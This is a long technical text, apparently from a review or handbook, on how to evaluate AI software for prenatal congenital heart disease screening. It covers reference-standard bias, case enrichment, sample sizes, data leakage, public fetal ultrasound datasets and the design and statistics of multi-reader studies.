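Incorporation bias occurs when a test's output influences the reference standard used to judge it. Lam-Rachlin, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of an AI Software for Major CHD Screening in a Prenatal Diagnostic Center*, evaluated BrightHeart's software on 1,253 scans in ordinary care. Sonographers could see the AI's findings on a tablet during the scan, and the researchers based the reference diagnosis on clinical reports and any available follow-up. A sonographer who sees an alarm will look harder and may record a doubtful abnormality, so the alarm is counted as correct. If the AI raises no alarm and the sonographer looks less carefully, a missed defect may be counted as a correct negative. Specialists reviewed every scan in person, which reduces this risk if they reached their conclusions without the AI's output.

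The bias can be large. Suppose 100 fetuses are affected, and the AI flags 60 of them along with 396 healthy ones. Sonographers, swayed by the flags, report a possible defect in all 60 and in 100 of the healthy ones. Unaided, they also find 20 of the 40 affected fetuses that the AI missed. Judged by those reports, the AI has 160 correct flags and 20 misses, so its sensitivity appears to be 89% when it is really 60%.

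When the scans are already archived, it is easy to hide the AI's output from the people who decide whether each fetus was affected. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's summary of its clearance of BrightHeart's software (FDA, 2025), the company's expert panel worked independently of the device. Hiding the output is harder during live care, because withholding an alarm from the clinicians may harm a patient.

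### Terminations, lost babies and defects that appear late

After a termination there is no baby to examine, and often no post-mortem either. In *Prenatal diagnosis and pregnancy outcomes of 1492 fetuses with congenital heart disease*, 783 of the pregnancies ended in termination, and pathologists examined 147 of those fetuses. Researchers can accept the prenatal diagnosis for the unexamined fetuses, but then any false alarm among them counts as correct. They can also exclude these fetuses, but that removes defects that clinicians had found and makes the clinicians look worse.

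The Dutch comparison by Athalye and colleagues has this second problem. It took its cases from the PRECOR registry and included only babies who were born and needed heart surgery in their first year, so it left out pregnancies that ended after a diagnosis. Sonographers had found 35 of the 66 defects, or 53%. If the study had also counted 34 pregnancies that ended after a correct diagnosis (an invented number), the sonographers would have found 69 of 100. The researchers point out that 53% is not the region's overall detection rate. The registry did include babies whether or not their defect was found before birth, so it could supply the 31 missed cases that the comparison needed.

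Researchers also lose track of some babies after birth. The 2025 coarctation study excluded 12 of its 101 fetuses because their records after birth were incomplete. Babies who died or had surgery at another hospital are easy to lose track of, and they are more likely than most to have had a defect. Researchers can test how much the missing records affect the result by calculating it twice, counting the lost babies first as healthy and then as affected.

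Other defects are not yet visible at 20 weeks. Coarctation often progresses during pregnancy and can become dangerous within days of birth, when the ductus arteriosus closes, according to *The Predictive Value of the CSA Index in the Prenatal Diagnosis of Aortic Coarctation*. A baby whose scan looked normal may therefore need surgery soon after birth. This counts as a miss for a screening programme, but it would be unfair to blame whoever read the scan for misreading it.

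In the PROMETHEUS trial, Day and colleagues found minor heart abnormalities after birth in three babies from the healthy group but kept the babies in that group, because routine screening could not have been expected to detect the abnormalities. That seems reasonable for a tiny hole or a mildly narrow valve. But every defect that researchers reclassify as undetectable raises sensitivity, so they should list the exempt defects before they see the results.

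### When the reference standard is wrong

Even if researchers check every fetus, the check can be wrong. A perfect tool would flag all 100 affected fetuses in the clinic of 10,000 and no healthy ones. But the reference standard might identify only 80 of the 100 and wrongly label 20 healthy fetuses as having CHD.

| | Reference says CHD | Reference says no CHD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tool flags the fetus | 80 | 20 | 100 |
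| Perfect tool does not flag the fetus | 20 | 9,880 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The perfect tool appears to have a sensitivity of 80% and to raise 20 false alarms. A tool that makes exactly the same mistakes as the reference appears to have 100% sensitivity and specificity, although it misses a fifth of the defects. Reference errors that are independent of the tool's errors usually make a good tool look worse, while shared errors make it look better. Shared errors are a risk here because developers often train AI on labels from the same kind of experts who later judge it.

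### The standards behind the main studies

The six studies in the table used very different standards, and each can support a narrower claim than a general one about accuracy.

| Study | How researchers decided who was affected | Main weakness | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnaout and colleagues | Clinical report and experts' check of the images, plus newborn health records for scans from 2012 on | Excluded cases if experts disagreed and there was no diagnosis after birth | The AI separates clear cases of complex CHD from normal hearts |
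| Athalye and colleagues | Registry of babies who had heart surgery in their first year | No terminated pregnancies; normal cases chosen because clinicians had called them normal | The AI flags severe defects in live-born babies, including some that sonographers missed |
| Sonio reader study, Morisset and colleagues | Majority of three experts on a single image | No link to the baby's diagnosis | Doctors using the AI agree more often with experts about eight visible findings |
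| BrightHeart reader study, FDA summary | Majority of three paediatric cardiologists on the images and clips of the examination | Establishes suspicious findings, not disease | Doctors using the AI recognise those findings more often |
| PROMETHEUS, Day and colleagues | Fetal echocardiography before enrolment, and follow-up after birth for 73 of 78 | Only CHD that clinicians had already detected; no planned terminations | How two ways of scanning compare on defects that specialists can find before birth |
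| BrightHeart clinic evaluation, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues | Clinical reports and existing follow-up | Sonographers could see the AI's output; only four severe cases | How often the AI raises an alarm that clinicians do not share |

Arnaout's exclusion rule removes cases on which experts disagree. These are likely to be the hard ones, so removing them makes both the AI and the clinicians look more accurate. PROMETHEUS has the strongest reference standard of the six for its own question. Each woman had both scans, so any error in the reference applied to both. Such errors still make non-inferiority easier to show, as poor images do.

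None of the six studies could show that a tool finds more defects in an ordinary screening population. To show this, researchers would need to know the outcome of every pregnancy, including terminations, and follow babies for about a year after birth. The people recording the diagnoses would also have to work without seeing the AI's results. National registers like those that Huang's team linked in England could supply most of this information. They would also help identify false alarms, since a flagged baby who never appears in them probably has no serious defect.

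## Choosing the cases and how many are needed

Once researchers have a way to tell which fetuses had a heart defect, they choose which scans to test the tool on. With *consecutive* sampling, they take every eligible scan a clinic does over some period. With *random* sampling, they draw scans by chance from a longer list. Either way, heart defects are as rare in the study as in the clinic, so even a big study contains few affected fetuses.

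Saphier and Saphier (2026), in *Retrospective Analysis of AI Alarm Rate in Prenatal Cardiac Screening*, ran BrightHeart's software on scans that one American specialist had done between 2014 and 2025. Of the 1,858 scans the software analysed, 1,753 showed a normal heart and 100 showed a minor suspected abnormality, which leaves at most five fetuses with anything worse. The sample is suitable for measuring the false-alarm rate, which was the aim, but it has too few serious abnormalities to measure sensitivity.

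Including both normal and abnormal scans does not make a sample representative, either. *Whole examination AI estimation of fetal biometrics from 20-week ultrasound scans* used recordings from a London screening clinic, whether the scan was normal or abnormal. But the women were volunteers, the clinic used a single model of scanner, and operator errors, technical faults and withdrawals cut 10,000 examinations to 7,309.

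Most researchers therefore use *enrichment*. They take all the affected fetuses they can find, often from a specialist heart clinic, and add a sample of healthy ones. *Towards Whole-Study Screening for Congenital Heart Disease in Fetal Ultrasound* (Azzam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 177 fetuses, 72 of them with CHD. An ordinary clinic would need to scan about 7,200 women to find 72 cases.

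### What enrichment does to the results

Enrichment inflates positive predictive value, which depends on prevalence. On 100 affected and 100 healthy fetuses, the tool from the clinic of 10,000 would have a positive predictive value of 96% instead of 19%. This is easy to correct if the healthy fetuses in the test are a random sample of those in the clinic. The clinic has 99 times as many healthy fetuses, so 4 false alarms in the test correspond to 396 in the clinic.

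Sensitivity and specificity depend on which affected and healthy fetuses the researchers chose (the *spectrum effect*), though they do not depend on prevalence in this way. English clinicians find 94.2% of cases of hypoplastic left heart syndrome before birth and 44.6% of isolated ventricular septal defects. If nine in ten affected fetuses in a test set had the first defect and one in ten the second, the same clinicians would have a sensitivity of 89%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 50%.

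AI models also identify some defects less accurately than others. The model that Azzam's team built correctly identified 92% of critical defects but only 69% of non-critical ones. Part of that gap comes from hearts that the model flagged but put in the wrong category, so the gap in detection alone is probably smaller.

The choice of healthy fetuses also affects the results. *uFlowAM* describes a test on 650 early-pregnancy scans, all from fetuses referred for suspected CHD or because they were at higher risk. Healthy fetuses in such a group may look more suspicious than those in a screening clinic, which would lower specificity. Clinicians had already suspected CHD in some of the affected fetuses, which would raise sensitivity. Using clean, well-centred scans of healthy hearts raises specificity.

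Enrichment can also bias the comparison, because clinicians who expect disease call more hearts abnormal, while software with a fixed threshold applies the same cutoff whatever the mix of cases.

A model's probabilities can still reflect how common CHD was in its training data. In the data that Azzam's team trained on, 41% of fetuses had CHD. Suppose a model learns to give accurate probabilities on data like these and rates a heart as 50% likely to be abnormal. The odds of CHD were 41 to 59 before the image and 1 to 1 after it, so the image raised them by a factor of 59 ÷ 41, or 1.44. In a clinic where 1% of fetuses have CHD, the same image should give a probability of about 1.4%. Developers therefore have to choose a new threshold for screening.

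### How many affected fetuses a study needs

To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within *d* on either side, with 95% confidence, a study needs roughly

number of affected fetuses = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*².

Estimating a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.0025, or 196, affected cases. The table shows how many unselected scans would yield that many, with other sizes for comparison. The last column counts only severe CHD.

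| Affected fetuses | Precision if sensitivity is 85% | Scans needed at 1% prevalence | Scans needed at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 (Azzam's test on Colombian scans) | ±15 points | 2,300 | 7,700 |
| 37 (Arnaout's main test) | ±12 points | 3,700 | 12,300 |
| 72 (Azzam's test on the team's own data) | ±8 points | 7,200 | 24,000 |
| 196 | ±5 points | 19,600 | 65,000 |
| 784 | ±2.5 points | 78,400 | 261,000 |

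England does 65,000 scans in about six weeks, so a study of that size is feasible for a national programme but not for a single hospital. Measuring specificity takes far fewer scans, since about 1,500 healthy fetuses are enough to estimate a specificity of 96% to within one percentage point. An enriched study therefore needs around 1,700 scans, compared with 19,600 for a consecutive one.

Showing that a tool is no worse than clinicians takes more cases. In the earlier example of 400 hearts, the tool and the clinicians disagreed on 21%. If they disagree that often but are equally good overall, researchers need about 660 affected fetuses to have an 80% chance of showing that the tool is at most five percentage points worse.

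In the studies that D'Alberti and colleagues reviewed, the median test set had 150 abnormal records, with an interquartile range of 31 to 319. Most of these records are single images or clips, and one fetus can supply many of them, so the median is further from 196 than it looks. Images of the same heart tend to be easy or hard together. If 150 images came from 30 hearts, five each, and the correlation between results on images of the same heart was 0.8, they would be equivalent to only 150 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 36, independent images. A confidence interval that treated them as 150 separate cases would be much too narrow.

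### Leakage

Leakage happens when a model gets information about the test answers that it would not have in a clinic. This most often happens when the same patients' images are in both the training set and the test set. The model can then recognise a particular fetus instead of the defect. *CARDIUM* (Vega, Ceballos and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier CHD model that was 100% accurate when tested on patients it had trained on and 92% accurate on new ones.

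Splitting a collection at random, image by image, almost guarantees that images from the same patient end up in both the training and test sets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a widely used set of 3,064 brain scan images from only 233 patients. In one collection derived from it, 201 test images could be traced back to the original set, and 192 of those had another image from the same patient in the training set. Some fetal datasets lack the patient identifiers needed to check for this overlap. *Text-prompted foundation-model segmentation of intrapartum fetal ultrasound* used 1,358 such images, taken during labour, and acknowledges that it cannot rule out leakage.

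Repeat scans are easy to overlook. A woman with a suspicious anomaly scan usually goes on to fetal echocardiography, often in another department, so one affected fetus may appear under two dates and two record numbers.

A saved image can also show that the sonographer suspected a defect, because she may have measured the structure, typed a label or switched on colour Doppler, which shows blood flow. A model can learn to associate callipers on a ventricle with a defect. Azzam's team removed text, measurements and annotations from every frame for this reason. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) found that even image geometry alone predicted the label in a public mammography archive, with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance.

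CARDIUM, a Colombian dataset that combines fetal heart images with the mother's medical records, has a less obvious risk that the records reveal the diagnosis. The team merged each woman's records from the whole pregnancy, including some from after the scan, and kept the highest recorded risk level. A doctor who has just seen an abnormal heart may well raise that level. Adding the records improved the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, from 0.69 to 0.80, but some of that gain may come from notes that would not exist at the time of screening.

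If affected and healthy fetuses come from different places, a model can classify them by recognising where the scans were made. In the data that Azzam's team assembled, 356 of the 357 affected fetuses came from hospitals in and around Nebraska, while 341 of the 512 healthy ones came from public datasets collected in Europe and Africa. A model that only recognised Nebraska scans and called them all abnormal would have a sensitivity of nearly 100%, a specificity of 67% and an AUC of about 0.83.

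The team's model did better than that, with an AUC of 0.985. It correctly classified 99% of healthy fetuses, which must include most of those from Nebraska, so the origin of the scans cannot explain the whole result. It may explain more of the results for the two older models in the same comparison, which had AUCs of 0.86 and 0.87. On Colombian scans, before any adjustment, all three models performed close to chance.

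The basic protection is to split the data by mother before doing anything else, so that all of a woman's images, clips, repeat scans and later pregnancies are on the same side of the split. The test patients must also stay out of any preliminary training on unlabelled images, as they did in the study by Azzam's team.

Splitting by site is stricter, because the researchers hold back every scan from one or more hospitals for testing. *A multi-centre, multi-device benchmark dataset for landmark-based comprehensive fetal biometry* (2025) found that testing a measurement tool at the centre where it was trained substantially overestimated its performance elsewhere. For a tool that flags abnormalities, each hospital should supply scans of both affected and healthy fetuses. Otherwise the model can still score well by telling hospitals apart.

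### Scans that the tool cannot read

No tool can analyse every scan. BrightHeart's software needs at least two seconds of video of each of three heart views, and only 47% of the 3,925 examinations in Saphier and Saphier's study met that requirement. The specialist had not recorded them for use with the software, so a clinic that adopted it could probably meet the requirement more often. But the study's alarm rate applies only to the 47% that met it.

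Suppose a tool gives no result for 20% of the scans in the clinic of 10,000, and has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 96% on the rest. Its measured performance depends on how researchers count the scans without a result.

| Refused scans | Sensitivity | False alarms | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 76 of 80 (95%) | 317 of 7,920 | 96% |
| Counted as not flagged | 76 of 100 (76%) | 317 of 9,900 | 97% |
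| Counted as flagged | 96 of 100 (96%) | 2,297 of 9,900 | 77% |

Leaving out the refusals makes both figures look good, but no clinic could achieve both at once for all its patients. The last row is the fair one if the clinic calls women back after a refusal, and the middle row is the fair one if it does nothing further.

The example also assumes that the tool refuses healthy and affected fetuses equally often, which is optimistic. Malformed hearts don't look like the standard views that these tools search for. The part of Azzam's model that picks out heart images found 76% of the heart images in healthy fetuses and 58% in affected ones, even though the team had trained it on both.

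A careful study reports accuracy under the best and worst assumptions about inconclusive results. Innolitics' *Fetal EchoScan*, a summary of the US regulator's file on BrightHeart's software, gives a sensitivity of 98.7% or 97.7% and a specificity of 97.7% or 96.3%, depending on how the testers counted these results. The range is narrow because the software reached a conclusion on 98.8% of the 877 examinations in the company's test. A clinic would also need to know how many of its own scans meet the software's requirements.

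### Subgroups

A tool may do worse for some women than for others, so a protocol should state that results will be checked separately by gestational age, maternal body mass index, scanner maker, type of defect, ethnicity and twin pregnancy. The fetal heart is smaller at 18 weeks than at 22, a high maternal body mass index blurs the image, and each scanner maker processes images differently.

Most of these groups will be too small to interpret. With 196 affected fetuses split into two equal groups, the difference in sensitivity between the groups has an uncertainty of about ±10 points. If one in five of the mothers is obese, about 39 of the affected fetuses are in that group, and its sensitivity has an uncertainty of ±11 points. Dividing those 39 equally among three scanner makers increases the uncertainty to ±19 points for each maker. D'Alberti and colleagues planned to compare results by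 gestational age and type of clinic, but 15 studies together did not provide enough data.

Checking many groups also produces false findings. If a tool works equally well in 20 independent groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly different at the usual 5% level. It is better to name two or three groups in advance, include extra affected fetuses from them, and give the number of cases beside the results for all other groups. A small group can reveal a severe failure, but a good result from 13 fetuses is very weak evidence that the tool works well in that group.

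There are usually no data on twins. Both clinic studies of BrightHeart's software, by Saphier and Saphier and by Lam‐Rachlin and colleagues, covered only single pregnancies. According to Innolitics, the software is not intended for multiple pregnancies or for heterotaxy, a condition in which organs lie on the wrong side of the body and the heart is often malformed.

### Public datasets

Few hospitals share fetal scans, so many teams rely on the same small public collections. *On the public dissemination and open sourcing of ultrasound resources* (2025) found 72 public ultrasound datasets, five of them fetal. Anver, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2025) counted 14 fetal datasets in *Publicly Available Fetal Ultrasound Databases*, presumably because they searched more widely for them. The table covers the main datasets that Fiorentino, Moccia and colleagues (2025) examined in *Uncovering ethical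 biases in publicly available fetal ultrasound datasets*, plus CARDIUM and a first-trimester collection that Pu, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *FUSEP*.

| Dataset | Size | Source | Fetuses with a known malformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FETAL_PLANES_DB | 12,400 images, 1,792 women | Two hospitals in Barcelona | None identified |
| HC18 (heads) | 1,334 images, 551 women | One Dutch hospital | None |
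| FASSD (abdomens) | About 1,500 images, 169 women | One Brazilian hospital | None |
| MFUSPAC | 450 images, 125 women | Five African countries | None identified |
| FUSEP | 4,017 images, 2,514 pregnancies | Three hospitals | None |
| CARDIUM | 6,558 images, 1,103 women | Fetal medicine unit in Colombia | About 79, all with CHD |

Most of these datasets can be used to train a tool to find views or take measurements, but not to measure its sensitivity for malformations. Fiorentino's team also found that the datasets they examined included no twins and did not record the mothers' nationality. One sonographer labelled all of FETAL_PLANES_DB, and another labelled all of HC18. MFUSPAC is the most geographically varied, but each country used a different scanner, so if a tool did badly in Malawi, nobody could tell whether the scanner or the population was responsible.

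CARDIUM includes 79 fetuses with heart defects, which would give estimates precise only to about ±8 points. All its images come from one manufacturer's scanners, an expert discarded poor-quality images, and the team excluded twins. Affected fetuses have about 14 images each and healthy ones about five, so a model given all of a patient's images could use their number as a clue to whether the fetus is affected.

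Newer collections are larger, but they reuse some older data. *A multicentre benchmark dataset for comprehensive landmark-based fetal ultrasound biometry* has 4,513 images from four sites and seven devices, including the HC18 images. *FETAL-GAUGE* (2025) has 42,036 images, of which about 19,000 show phantoms, artificial models used in place of a fetus. It splits the data by patient where the source had no split, and otherwise keeps the source's split, including any leakage in it.

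In *Heartbeat*, Rodríguez, Pérez and colleagues (2026) have since published a second dataset of fetal heart images and clinical records. Several of them also worked on CARDIUM, so anyone who trains a model on one dataset and tests it on the other should first check that no woman appears in both.

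## Designing and analysing a reader study

Once researchers have a set of cases and know which fetuses were affected, they can test whether the AI helps clinicians. They usually run a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, in which several clinicians interpret the same stored cases with and without the AI. Morisset and colleagues tested Sonio's software this way, with 13 doctors and 750 images.

### Running the sessions

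The readers should resemble the people who will use the tool. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the FDA's guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities, warns that a few readers from one clinic may not represent all users. Morisset's team recruited five specialists in high-risk pregnancy, six obstetrician-gynaecologists and two radiologists, all licensed in the United States, with 2 to more than 30 years of experience. That mix suits American practices but is less informative about English sonographers, who assess the heart while scanning.

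Most studies have few readers. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* reviewed 51 studies, which had a median of six readers, and 35 had fewer than ten. The median was 5.5 in the 34 studies of AI for cancer imaging that Zhao, Packer and colleagues reviewed in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025). Hillis and Schartz (2018) say in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* that researchers need at least four readers, and preferably more, if they want the result to apply to other clinicians.

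Before the first session, the readers practise with the software and the scoring scale on cases that are not in the test, so that they are not still learning the interface while the researchers measure its effect. Morisset's team trained the doctors on the viewing platform but did not tell them which eight findings the AI looked for. In the AI session, the screen showed the AI's answer for each finding relevant to the view. This gave the doctors a kind of checklist as well as the AI's opinion, and part of any gain could have come from the checklist. Giving the unaided readers the same list would have separated the two effects.

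Each reader should see the cases in a different random order, because people's judgements drift as they work. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings of Norwegian mammograms in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* and found that radiologists raised fewer alarms, both true and false, later in a batch. Willis (2012) studied junior doctors reading X-rays and found that their sensitivity and specificity may change with how common abnormal films are. Most likely, they adjusted their threshold to the results they had just seen.

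Every reader reads every case twice, once with the AI and once without. If everyone used the AI in the second session, the researchers could mistake the advantage of having already seen the cases for an effect of the AI. Researchers can address this by counterbalancing the order. In the first session, readers get a random half of the cases with the AI and the other half without, and in the second session the halves swap. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, examined 68 published experiments in which memory could have affected the result and found that the order of conditions could have created bias in 15 of them.

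A gap between the sessions, known as a washout, gives readers time to forget the cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks. The median gap in the experiments that Haygood and colleagues examined was 14 days. They cite evidence that readers recognise some images after a few days but have no conscious memory of them after 50 days. People's recognition of ordinary pictures drops sharply over the first month, although they may remember some for a year. Four weeks is therefore a sensible minimum, but readers may remember a very unusual heart for longer.

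In a counterbalanced study, any memory that survives the washout tends to hide the AI's effect. Readers who remember the AI's answers will do better when they later read without it, and those who remember their own earlier opinions may stick to them when they later read with it. Morisset's team left at least 28 days between sessions and randomised the order of the images, but did not report in their methods whether some of the doctors started with the AI.

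For each case, the reader decides whether it is abnormal and gives a confidence score, from 1 to 10 in the Sonio study. The researchers use the scores to draw a ROC curve for each reader, with and without the AI, and compare the average AUCs. They must set this main outcome, and the rule for success, before anyone reads a case. Morisset's team tested for superiority, with the gain in AUC as a main outcome.

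A company whose tool fails a reader study might retrain it and repeat the study on the same cases. The FDA discourages this because both software and readers can become tuned to a test set, and it recommends newly collected cases for a retrained algorithm. It also advises against adding cases to the test set based on how the software performed on them.

### When the AI's output appears, and who reads what

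Some tools show their output only after the clinician has formed an opinion, and others show it from the start. The study should show the output at the same point as in clinical use.

In a *sequential* study, the reader gives an unaided answer, then sees the AI's output and immediately gives a second answer. No washout is necessary, because the reader is supposed to remember the case, and the comparison is precise because the reader is in the same state of mind for both answers. But the second answer follows a second look, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. Readers who know they will see the AI's output may also hesitate to call a case abnormal the first time, which exaggerates the AI's effect. The FDA suggests withholding the output for a random share of the cases and telling readers which ones only after their first answer, so that they treat every first answer as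 possibly final.

In a *concurrent* study, the AI's output is on the screen from the start, and doctors read the images unaided in another session, separated by a washout period. Sonio's software shows its output from the start, so Morisset's team chose the right design for it. This design adds noise, because the same doctor can read the same image differently a month later.

A study is *fully crossed* if every reader reads every case under both conditions. This design gives the most precise result for a given number of cases, which is valuable when affected fetuses are scarce, but it takes a lot of work. Morisset's 13 doctors made 19,500 readings between them.

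Split designs reduce each reader's workload. In one such design, separate groups of clinicians read with and without the AI, but differences between the groups add to the uncertainty. Hillis and Schartz give an example in which researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. With about 135 cases, the study needs eight readers if everyone reads under both conditions and 20 if each condition has its own readers. Because the same clinicians can read with an AI tool switched on and off, using separate groups is a poor choice for testing one.

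A better design usually divides the readers and the cases into groups, and each group reads its own cases under both conditions. This needs more readers or more cases than a fully crossed study of the same precision, but each reader has fewer cases to read.

### Why 9,750 readings are worth far fewer

Morisset's 13 doctors made 9,750 readings in each session. Treating these readings as independent would make the confidence interval much too narrow.

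When 13 doctors read the same images, their results are correlated. If a defect is barely visible in one image, most of them will miss it, and the thirteenth miss adds little information to the first twelve. Suppose the doctors each read 250 abnormal images, giving 3,250 readings, and sensitivity is 80%. Treating all the readings as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of ±1.4 percentage points. If the correlation between two doctors' results on the same image is 0.4 (an invented but plausible figure), the 3,250 readings provide only as much information as 3,250 ÷ (1 + 12 × 0.4), or about 560, independent readings, and the interval widens to ±3.3 points. Even 1,000 doctors reading those 250 images would provide no more information than 625 independent readings.

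The other reason is that each doctor made 750 readings. A doctor who trusts the AI will tend to gain from it on many images, while one who ignores it will gain on none. A hospital wants to know how much its own doctors would gain, and the evidence on that comes from 13 doctors, however many images they read.

The readers in a study are a random sample of the clinicians who might use the tool, and the cases are a random sample of the scans they might see. An analysis can treat either group as fixed, which gives a narrower confidence interval, but the result then applies only to the readers or cases in the study. In Hillis and Schartz's example, a study with five readers needs 213 cases if the result is to apply to other readers as well, and 126 if it only has to apply to those five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough to generalise to other readers.

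The 750 images also came from only 287 examinations. Morisset's team analysed them image by image, which ignores the similarity between images of the same fetus, so their intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

### The variance of the gain in AUC

One of the most widely used ways to allow for both samples is a model that the statisticians Obuchowski and Rockette published in 1995. It describes the AUC that reader *j* achieves in condition *i*, which is either with or without the AI, as

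AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the overall average and τᵢ is the average effect of the condition. Rⱼ is how much better or worse reader j is than the average reader, and (τR)ᵢⱼ is how much the condition's effect on that reader differs from the average effect. The error εᵢⱼ is the difference between the AUC measured on this set of cases and the AUC the reader would achieve over an unlimited number of cases. It comes from which cases happen to be in the set and from the reader's own inconsistency. The errors are correlated because the readers interpret the same cases.

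To find the gain from the AI, researchers subtract each reader's unaided AUC from the aided one. Rⱼ then cancels out, since a good reader is good in both sessions. The variance of one reader's gain is 2(σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov1), and the covariance between two readers' gains is 2(Cov2 − Cov3). Averaging over *r* readers gives

variance of the mean gain = (2/*r*) × [σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov1 + (*r* − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)].

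The table defines the terms and gives illustrative values of the same order of magnitude as those Hillis and Schartz estimated from a real study of MRI scans.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| σ²_TR | Half the variance of the true gain from one reader to another | 0.0004 |
| σ²_ε | Variance of the error in one reader's AUC | 0.0012 |
| Cov1 | Covariance of the same reader's errors with and without the AI | 0.0005 |
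| Cov2 | Covariance of two readers' errors in the same condition | 0.0005 |
| Cov3 | Covariance of two readers' errors in different conditions | 0.0004 |

A σ²_TR of 0.0004 means the true gains of 95% of readers lie within about 0.055 of the average. If the average gain were 0.05, a few readers would gain nothing from the AI or do slightly worse with it.

With five readers, the variance is (2/5) × (0.0011 + 4 × 0.0001) = 0.0006, so the standard error is about 0.024. With 15 readers, the standard error is 0.018. As the number of readers grows, the variance approaches 2 × (Cov2 − Cov3), or 0.0002, so the standard error cannot fall below 0.014. If the cases happen to suit the AI, every reader benefits, and adding readers can't correct for that.

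More cases do reduce that limit, because the error variance and all three covariances are roughly inversely proportional to the number of cases. σ²_TR doesn't shrink, because it reflects real differences between readers. The table gives the standard error for different combinations.

| Readers | Original cases | Twice as many cases | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
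| 15 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0 |

In this example, doubling the cases improves a five-reader study almost as much as tripling the readers, and it takes fewer readings. But it requires twice as many affected fetuses, which may be harder to find than ten more readers.

The formula also gives the standard error for a split design. Suppose 15 readers form three groups of five, and each group reads a different third of the original cases. The standard error is then 0.022, compared with 0.018 if all 15 readers read every case. Five readers reading every case would do the same total number of readings as the split design, but with a slightly higher standard error of 0.024.

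Five readers also give only a rough estimate of how much readers vary, so the analysis multiplies the standard error by 2.26 in this example, instead of the usual 1.96. The 95% confidence interval is therefore the measured gain ± 0.055. If the researchers measured a gain of 0.05, they could not rule out that the AI had no effect. If they were testing for non-inferiority with a margin of 0.05, they would fail to show it even if they measured no difference.

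Morisset's team used a different method, available in the iMRMC software. The AUC calculated directly from the scores is an average over every pairing of an abnormal case with a normal one, with ties counting as half. Statisticians call such an average a U-statistic and can calculate its variance directly from the scores. According to Hillis and Schartz, this makes it easier to plan a study whose ratio of abnormal to normal cases differs from the pilot's. However, the method works only for U-statistics, whereas the Obuchowski–Rockette model also works for other measures of accuracy.

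### From confidence scores to referrals

A higher AUC does not always mean that clinicians make better referral decisions. Suppose a reader scores 100 affected and 100 healthy fetal hearts from 1 to 10 and refers every fetus that scores 6 or more. Without the AI, the reader scores 60 of the affected hearts 8 and the other 40 hearts 3, and scores 10 of the healthy hearts 8 and the other 90 hearts 3. The AUC is 0.75. With the AI, the reader raises the scores of the 40 missed hearts from 3 to 5. The AUC increases to 0.93, but the reader refers the same fetuses, so sensitivity stays at 60% and specificity at 90%.

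If the AI makes readers more willing to call a heart abnormal but no better at telling normal from abnormal, they find more defects and raise more false alarms. The AUC stays the same, although staff in a screening programme would notice the change immediately.

The FDA recommends calculating sensitivity and specificity from an explicit decision, such as whether to refer the patient, rather than from a cut-off applied to the scores afterwards. The reader can make the decision first and then give a score that agrees with it. The agency suggests using a measure based on the ROC curve for the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. This makes sense for comparing readers, since the area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on where each one sets the threshold. But in prenatal screening the yes-or-no decision determines who sees a specialist, so a study shows little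 if the AI improves readers' AUC but not their decisions.

Sometimes the reader also has to locate the abnormality correctly. A reader might call a heart abnormal because one ventricle looks small, when the ventricles are normal and the great arteries are swapped. If the only question is whether to refer the woman, this counts as a success, because the specialist will examine the whole heart. It shouldn't count as one if the tool is supposed to point out the defect, or if the reader's description will guide treatment.

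Two variants of the ROC curve account for location. The localisation ROC (LROC) curve gives credit for an abnormal case only if the reader also marks the right place. The free-response ROC (FROC) curve allows several marks on one case and plots sensitivity against the number of false marks per set of images. Researchers have to decide beforehand how close a mark must be to count as correct, for example whether it must overlap the true area or have its centre inside that area, because a looser rule gives a higher score.

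### The laboratory effect

Readers in a study know they are being tested, they see many more abnormal cases than they would at work, and their mistakes harm nobody. The resulting difference in their accuracy is called the laboratory effect. The best evidence on its size comes from breast screening.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the women whose mammograms the radiologists read had cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic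 to 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A lower threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal explains only part of the rise in sensitivity. Under the standard bell-curve model of a ROC curve, a rise in false alarms from 20% to 27% should have raised sensitivity from 70% to about 77%, but sensitivity rose to 88%. The radiologists probably also searched more thoroughly in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues cite experiments in which people who rarely find a target tend to stop looking sooner.

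The size of the effect is uncertain. Only one radiologist read each case in the clinic, so the 30% miss rate is based on 50 readings and could plausibly be as low as 17% or as high as 43%. The team acknowledges that the two settings also differed in ways other than the number of cancers.

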